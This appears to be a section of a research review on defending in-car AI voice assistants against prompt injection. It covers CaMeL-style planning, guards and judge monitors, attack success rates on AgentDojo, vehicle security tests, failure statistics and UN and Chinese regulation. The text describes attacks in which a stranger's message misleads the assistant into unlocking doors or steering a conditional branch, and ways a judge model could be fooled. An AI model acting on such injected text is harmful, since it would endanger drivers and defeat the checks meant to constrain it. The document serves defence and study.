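*CyberLLM* (Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues, 2026) adopts the four properties in a system for cars. Its language models search a vehicle's code, logs and network layout for security flaws and plan repairs, and a guard checks each step of a repair before it runs.

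The system labels each input with its source and level of trust when it arrives. The guard then requires every input that contributed to an action to come from an authenticated source, which is a stricter rule than Siu and colleagues' formula. In an assistant, this rule would block the unlock command if the software counted the stranger's message as a contributing input. It would also block some useful requests, such as a driver's request for directions to an address in a message from an unauthenticated sender.

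The guard checks action alignment twice. A fixed table lists which actions suit which objectives, and a separate language model acts as a judge. An action needs approval from both, so the judge can block an action that the table allows but can't permit one that the table forbids. Petrovic and colleagues argue that an attack on the other agents would not affect the judge. But the judge's prompt includes a description of the context, and if that description contains the attacker's text, the same attack could mislead the judge too.

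The experiments measure only how well the system finds vulnerabilities. The researchers planted 47 flaws in nine modules of car software. Fixed rules found 16 of them, and adding GPT-4o raised the total to about 33. No experiment gave the guard a manipulated input or counted the actions it blocked, so the conclusion that the system "never commits an unsafe action without approval" is based on the design alone. That reasoning is fairly strong for the table and the source labels, which ordinary code enforces, and weaker for the judge.

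Such a test would need a benchmark that specifies which sources are authenticated and what the user has authorised. Siu and colleagues point out that current benchmarks specify neither, so nobody can use them to score source authorisation. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) proposes building benchmarks around the same four properties.

### Planning before reading the message

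It is hard to tell which input caused an action when one model processes all of them. CaMeL, a design from 2025, avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the plan, while a quarantined model processes untrusted data and has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks the security policy before every tool call.

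In the car, the privileged model would turn "read out my new message" into a short program that fetches the message and passes it to the speech system. The program contains no unlock command, and the stranger's text can't add one because the privileged model never reads the message. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Only the user's request and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools, determine which actions are possible.

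The protection is weaker when the driver's request depends on a message. If the driver says "unlock the doors when Anna writes that she's here", the plan has to include an unlock command and a condition. A message can't add an action, but it can determine whether the planned one happens. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. Anyone who can send a convincing message in Anna's name can then unlock the car. The maker could forbid unlock commands that depend on a message, but the assistant would then have to refuse the driver's request.

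The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. An assistant's main agent might delegate messages to one agent and vehicle functions to another. Text that one agent treated as untrusted data can then reach another as part of its instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that this can defeat the protection even if every agent uses CaMeL. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any system of several such agents with an untrusted data source lacks control-flow integrity as a whole.

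Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects an instruction if any part of it depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 949 attack cases for each model and arrangement.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
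| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro account for nearly all of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn against calling it immune. The benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and in large-scale tests, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model evaluated. The best reason to trust CaMeL is therefore its structure, which doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

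That structure makes the agents less useful. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for the strongest two. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle data it hasn't seen. Requests to a car are often simpler than these tasks, so the loss might be smaller there, but the researchers didn't test a vehicle assistant.

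They also ran CaMeL without any of its optional policies on data, so the results cover only its control over which actions are possible. A car maker that added a policy on who may trigger the locks might lose useful requests more often. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and that features of the language make it difficult to analyse a plan before running it or to give strong guarantees about where information flows.

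### Where the record of the source ends

In a car, CaMeL's interpreter would run on the connected platform, and its record of where each value came from would stay there. The gateway and the door ECU receive only the unlock command, so any check on a value's source has to happen before the platform turns the tool call into a CAN frame.

An attacker who takes over the platform's operating system could skip CaMeL's interpreter and send an unlock command directly. CaMeL can prevent a message from adding such a command only while the software around it is intact. SECV would still restrict each application to its list even if the operating system were compromised.

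Researchers have also returned to Hardy's capabilities. *DelegateGuard* (2026) ties an agent's authority to a purpose and uses a monitor to separate what the model proposes from what may run. Authority that the driver granted for reading messages would not extend to the locks. The design also addresses permissions that an agent still holds after its task has ended, for example because the user cancelled the request.

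Other systems track influence through the model instead of isolating it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes FIDES, which labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and enforces those labels while the agent runs. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which also tracks indirect influence, such as a text that affects a later decision without appearing in it. On 400 scenarios built by its developers, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. But NeuroTaint works offline, from records of what an agent has already done, so it could help an investigator find out why a car's doors had unlocked but couldn't have prevented it.

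## Testing the protections and showing they are adequate

Most of the guarantees in the previous section hold only if the gateway, the limiter and the ECUs work as designed. In many countries, a maker must demonstrate this before it may sell the car. The main rules are in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations apply in the European Union and many other countries. The maker must test its security measures before approval, and an approval authority or its technical service then tests a vehicle too, alone or with the maker. The authority tests only a sample of the measures and concentrates on the risks that the maker rated high, so a protection against a risk rated low may never be tested by anyone outside the company.

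The regulation doesn't prescribe individual tests. For the examples in earlier sections, they could look like this:

| Protection | Test | Passing result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | Flip each of the 64 bits of a valid headlight frame, one at a time | The ECU rejects all 64 frames | It accepts the unaltered frame |
| Freshness value | Resend a recorded frame at once, after 256 newer ones, and after a restart | The ECU rejects it each time | It accepts a new frame each time |
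| Allow list | Send every possible identifier from the platform's connector | No unlisted identifier crosses the gateway | Every listed one does |
| Rate limit | Send ten lamp commands a second for a minute | The limiter accepts at most 9 | The driver's own switch still works |
| Command envelope | Send values just inside and just outside each bound | The receiver rejects those outside | It accepts those inside |
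| Vehicle-state rule | Request "headlights off" at many speeds, and with speed messages missing | The gateway refuses | It agrees when the car is parked |
| Timeout | Disconnect the sender | The function reaches its safe state in time | It recovers when the sender returns |

The controls are necessary because an ECU with no power would pass almost every rejection test. Similarly, the small Llama model never wrongly executed a command because it refused all of them.

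Sending a forged frame to the finished car also catches mistakes that a design review can miss. For example, AUTOSAR describes one of SecOC's override settings in two conflicting ways, and this test shows which description the software follows. The freshness test includes a restart because an ECU that keeps its counter only in working memory would lose it and might accept old frames again.

In tests of rate limits, the spacing of messages matters as much as their number. SECV's prototype, for example, handled recorded traffic from real cars but lost many short messages when they arrived in bursts. A tester should therefore send the shortest messages as fast as the bus allows, then check both what the limiter lets through and what happens to other traffic on the bus. UNECE lists flooding a CAN bus among the threats that vehicle makers must consider.

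The gateway's handling of missing speed readings needs two tests. In one, the messages stop while the car is moving. In the other, they stop while it is parked, and the car then drives off. A gateway that keeps using the last reading would pass the first test but fail the second, because it would still treat the moving car as parked.

Worst-case delay is harder to establish by measurement, because a delay longer than any seen in testing could still occur. On a CAN bus, engineers can calculate it. A frame with the highest priority waits for at most one frame already on the bus, which takes about a quarter of a millisecond at 4,000 frames a second. Lower-priority frames wait longer, but engineers can still calculate the limit if every sender keeps to its schedule. They can't do this for a model that runs in the cloud and responds over a mobile network. The maker can only set a deadline for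 the response, and the tester can check that the car behaves safely when the response misses it.

### Checking every case

Some of these protections have few enough possible inputs to test completely. A classic 11-bit CAN identifier has 2,048 possible values, so a tester can try every one from each of a gateway's three networks in 6,144 frames. A 29-bit identifier has 537 million possible values, which take about 37 hours per network to test at 4,000 frames a second.

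A command envelope that compares a new 16-bit value with the last one accepted has 2^32, or 4.3 billion, possible input pairs. A computer that checks ten million pairs a second can test them all in seven minutes. If the limits also depend on an eight-bit speed, the test takes 30 hours, and another 16-bit input raises that to 228 years. When there are too many inputs to test, engineers use formal verification, in which software proves that a property holds for all inputs without trying each one. This is practical for a few lines of code with fixed bounds, which is another reason to keep a checker simple.

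A complete check shows only that the code follows its rule. The rule may still be wrong, or the speed reading may be false.

A carmaker can't test a language model's judgement on every possible request. Even if drivers used only 1,000 different words, there would be 10^60 possible sequences of 20 words, and the model's answer can also depend on the conversation and the state of the car. The maker can only try some requests and estimate how often the model goes wrong.

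### How much a sample shows

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, it completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean run is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

This is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For 500 trials without a failure, it is 0.6%, or about one failure in 167 trials. The table shows the same calculation for results from earlier sections and for one illustrative target. Where there were failures, the range also has a lower limit.

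| Result | Observed rate | True rates compatible with it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 500 (Guarded-V2X) | 0% | Up to 0.6% |
| 3 failures in 500 (unguarded model) | 0.6% | 0.12% to 1.7% |
| 2 wrong executions in 161 (GPT-4o) | 1.2% | 0.15% to 4.4% |
| 0 failures in 30 million (illustrative) | 0% | Up to 1 in 10 million |

Guarded-V2X had no failures, but its true failure rate could still be the same as the rate observed in the unguarded model. If the two systems were equally likely to fail, three failures in 1,000 trials would all come from the same system about 25% of the time by chance. With 500 trials per system, one system would need six failures and the other none to bring that chance below the usual 5% threshold.

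The range for GPT-4o's wrong executions runs from about one in 660 to one in 23. A maker would probably judge an assistant very differently at one end than at the other. Even larger gaps can be inconclusive. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched 12 more of the 202 reference answers than GPT-4o did, but Afroze and colleagues found no significant difference between the two after correcting for ten comparisons. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the scenarios where one model was right and the other wrong.

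These ranges are also optimistic because they assume that the trials are independent and resemble what the car will encounter. If someone generates 500 attacks by rewording 25 originals, and each reworded version succeeds or fails with its original, the test has only 25 independent trials. Even if no attack succeeds, the true success rate could then be as high as 11%.

The last row of the table shows the testing needed for high assurance, at one failure in ten million requests. For a system that gets one request an hour, that is the ASIL B limit for components with a track record in use. A thousand copies of a model, each taking three seconds per request, could answer 30 million requests in 25 hours. Writing 30 million realistic requests and working out the right answer to each would be the hard part.

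### An attacker who adapts

An error rate averages over the test cases, but an attacker looks for the cases that fail. The 500 clean trials can't exclude an attack success rate of 0.6%, and at that rate someone who makes 500 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. They can make those attempts unobserved on their own car. A message that misleads the assistant may then work again on every car with the same software, whereas a correctly guessed MAC forges only one frame.

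Some ways of scoring risk hide this. Dewangan and Msahli give each kind of attack a score of

R = p × I × (1 − D)

where p is how likely the attack is, I is its impact and D is the share of attacks that the defences catch. They suggest estimating p from how often the attack appears in simulation logs, and they combine the scores into a weighted average. Imagine ten equally weighted kinds of attack, all with p and I equal to 1. If the defences always catch nine and never catch the tenth, the average risk is only 0.1. A real attacker would use the tenth every time. An average of this kind is reasonable for accidents, which don't choose where to happen.

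A tester can assume that an attack on the model has already succeeded. A test program takes the model's place and issues any tool call, in any order and at any speed, while the tester watches the gateway and the actuators. The result stays valid when the AI company replaces the model, whereas a model's measured error rate applies only to the version tested. But this test can't show how well the assistant follows the driver's wishes.

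### Which rules apply to which mistake

An unwanted "headlights off" command can have several causes. ISO 26262 covers the case where something is broken, and other documents cover the rest.

| Cause | Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's message misleads the assistant | UN Regulation No. 155 | Binding where countries apply it; amendments under discussion |
| The same | ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary standard, published in 2021 |
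| The assistant mishears or answers too late, though nothing is broken | ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard, published in 2022 |
| A trained component behaves in ways nobody intended | ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification, published in 2024 |

UN Regulation No. 155 requires a vehicle manufacturer to hold a certificate for its cybersecurity management, valid for up to three years, and to carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" of each vehicle type. The assessment must cover interactions between parts of the vehicle and with outside systems, which would include a language model in the cloud. The manufacturer must also manage its dependence on suppliers and secure any environment that runs aftermarket apps.

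An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider. It includes replayed messages, malicious CAN messages and corrupted third-party apps, but not prompt injection. The nearest entry is "accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source". Another covers tricking an innocent person, such as the owner, into enabling an attack, but in a prompt injection the attacker tricks the assistant. Makers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so they must still consider prompt injection. However, its absence from the list makes it easier for them to rate the risk low, and the authority then bases its sampling on that rating.

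The list may change, because a UN working group invited its members in September to consider a general refresh of the annex, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The group's other papers from June to November deal mainly with modified vehicles, component approval, identifying software versions and which authority issues certificates. None of their summaries mentions language models. A British proposal on aftermarket components is fairly close to the subject, but its August version covers only devices that draw power or read data, so it would exclude devices that send actuator commands, such as comma.ai's.

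ISO/SAE 21434 describes the engineering work behind such an assessment. The UN regulation maps closely to this standard, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page that the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, updated in May 2026. Engineers identify what needs protection, trace the paths an attacker could take, rate how feasible and how harmful each one is, and set and verify security goals. The standard prescribes no particular technology, so language models are not exempt even though it doesn't mention them. A path that runs from a text message through the assistant to the door locks should get a high feasibility rating, because sending a message takes no special equipment.

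Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that make a working system behave dangerously, such as road noise or a vague phrase. They test the known conditions, search for unknown ones and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also covers delay, which is the part that Feakins and colleagues apply to language models. It leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity engineering. The same "unlock" command therefore falls under ISO 21448 if the assistant misheard the driver and under ISO/SAE 21434 if it obeyed a stranger, so two teams may each assume that the other has dealt with it.

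ISO/PAS 8800 is the only one of the four written for AI. It calls for value alignment, meaning that a system's behaviour should match human values and the intent people expect it to serve, but according to Feakins and colleagues it covers this in only a few short sections. Its suggested methods include adversarial testing, robustness testing, ethical frameworks, reward modelling and value specification. Reward modelling means shaping a model through further training, which is expensive and mostly controlled by the AI company. For a language model, value specification amounts to written instructions in the prompt, which Feakins and colleagues call untested in safety-critical settings. Their safety argument for a steering function leaves gaps under both ISO standards, including how a safety monitor would work. A small independent checker can serve as that monitor, but only for a function with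 a clear limit.

### Rules on voice and physical controls

China's draft lighting standard, described in the first section, restricts voice commands directly. Compliance is hard to test by speaking to the system, because a tester could say "turn off the lights" in a hundred ways and still miss the phrase that works. Checking the gateway's allow list would be conclusive if the platform had no route to the lamps. But if the touchscreen is still allowed to switch the lamps off, voice and touch commands may leave the platform as identical messages. The maker then has to show that the software separates them inside the platform.

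Other Chinese rules instead guarantee an alternative to voice and touch. The physical-controls draft mentioned in the first section has become a mandatory standard, GB 4094-2026. The Next Web's *A rethink for China's carmakers as regulators tell them to fix quality* (2026) reports that the standard requires physical controls for 19 functions, including the wipers, the hazard lights and the switch that turns off driver assistance. Each control must be at least 10 mm square, stay in a fixed position and work without power. New models must comply from July 2027, and already approved models from January 2028. IGARR's *China* (2026), from a regulatory research institute in Brussels, lists no limit on voice control among the main technical changes in the March draft.

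On 10 October 2026, four Chinese ministries proposed further rules on unusual designs and on testing. The draft would require physical controls wherever lights, wipers or defrosting have virtual ones, 央广网 reports. These wouldn't stop the assistant from fogging the windscreen through a series of harmless commands, but the driver could undo it with a button. Makers would have to declare details of unusual designs for new models from 1 January 2027, and for approved models by 1 July. According to Global Times' *China proposes tougher vehicle designing, testing rules* (2026), they would also have to analyse how each design could fail in extreme conditions, and "new human-machine interactions" would need specific tests. That phrase could cover voice assistants, but the article doesn't make this clear.

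The draft also sets minimum amounts of testing. Gasgoo's *What Will Hinder the Next Batch of New Vehicles from Launching?* (2026) describes at least 30,000 kilometres of reliability tests and a year of tests through two winters and a summer. Makers must test unusual designs in real vehicles, with traceable data, and can't rely on simulation alone. They can't submit a vehicle model for approval if its verification is incomplete, according to Gasgoo's *Building a Car in 12 Months?* (2026). Consultation on the draft closed on 10 November.

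These distances are better suited to testing door handles than assistants. Driving 30,000 kilometres at an average of 50 km/h takes 600 hours. At one spoken request an hour, that gives only 600 requests, and even if none of them failed, the true failure rate could still be 0.5%. A cloud model might also change several times during the year.

Europe relies more on incentives. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, asks for physical controls for the indicators, hazard lights, horn, wipers and emergency call, but not for the headlights. The Next Web reports that a car without these controls loses a star, but the maker may still sell it.

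### Logs and monitoring after sale

To show what kind of software misread the request in the Z20, a log would need to include the transcript, the tool call, the model and software versions, the speed and light readings at that moment, the checker's decision and the final message to the lamp. A log kept only at the gateway would contain just that final message, which would not show the cause.

UN Regulation No. 155 requires makers to log data that helps detect attacks and to support forensic analysis of attempted and successful ones. It doesn't specify what the logs must contain, so a maker could comply without recording any tool calls. Storage is hardly an obstacle, since at two kilobytes per command and 50 commands a day, a year's log would take up 37 megabytes. Privacy is a more serious obstacle, because transcripts record what people say in their cars. Tesla's practice of promptly deleting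 transcripts protects its customers but also removes evidence. The regulation requires monitoring to respect drivers' privacy rights, particularly on consent, but lets the maker decide how to balance privacy against keeping evidence. It also lists the deletion of event logs as a threat, so a log on the connected platform needs protection from an attacker who takes over that platform.

China has a more specific rule for driver assistance. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, systems that combine functions such as steering and speed control must meet data-recording requirements. The ministry expects this to help investigators trace events. The standard doesn't cover a voice assistant that only operates lamps and locks.

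Monitoring a whole fleet can reveal errors that are too rare for any test to find. If each of the roughly 4 million GM cars eligible for Gemini received one request a day, an error that occurred once in a million requests would happen about four times a day. The maker would learn of these errors only if something flagged them. Two useful signs are a driver immediately reversing a command and a checker suddenly blocking far more commands than usual.

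The UN regulation requires this monitoring to be continual. The manufacturer must report on it at least once a year and confirm that its protections still work. An authority can withdraw the manufacturer's certificate if the reports or the response are inadequate. These duties last until no vehicle of the type remains in use, which may be decades after an AI company has retired the original language model. The regulation doesn't cover what happens if the manufacturer goes out of business, a question raised in a German paper from May 2026 (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

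### Taking a permission away

When monitoring reveals a dangerous command, the quickest remedy is to stop the assistant from sending it, as Lynk & Co did with its update. If the list of tools is in the cloud, the maker can remove a tool within minutes. But the gateway would still accept the command, so an attacker who controlled the platform could send it. Removing the command from the gateway's allow list blocks the attacker too, but the maker has to update every car.

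An attacker may also try to undo the update. UNECE's list of threats includes a replay attack that returns an ECU or gateway to older software, and attacks that block legitimate updates. After withdrawing a permission, a carmaker should test that the car refuses both the old software and the old command, and that the driver's own switch still works.

Updates can also need approval. Under the UN regulation, a maker must notify the authority of any change that affects a vehicle type's cybersecurity performance, and the authority can accept the change or ask for more tests. It isn't clear whether this covers a new language model in the cloud, which can change how the assistant behaves without changing the car. China's ministries set a stricter rule in an inspection campaign that began on 27 August 2026. Carmakers may not change a vehicle's technical parameters over the air once test samples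 are sealed. This prevents them from selling a car that differs from the one they submitted. The Next Web's report doesn't mention an exception for urgent safety fixes, so if a voice permission counted as a technical parameter, a repair like Lynk & Co's might have to wait.
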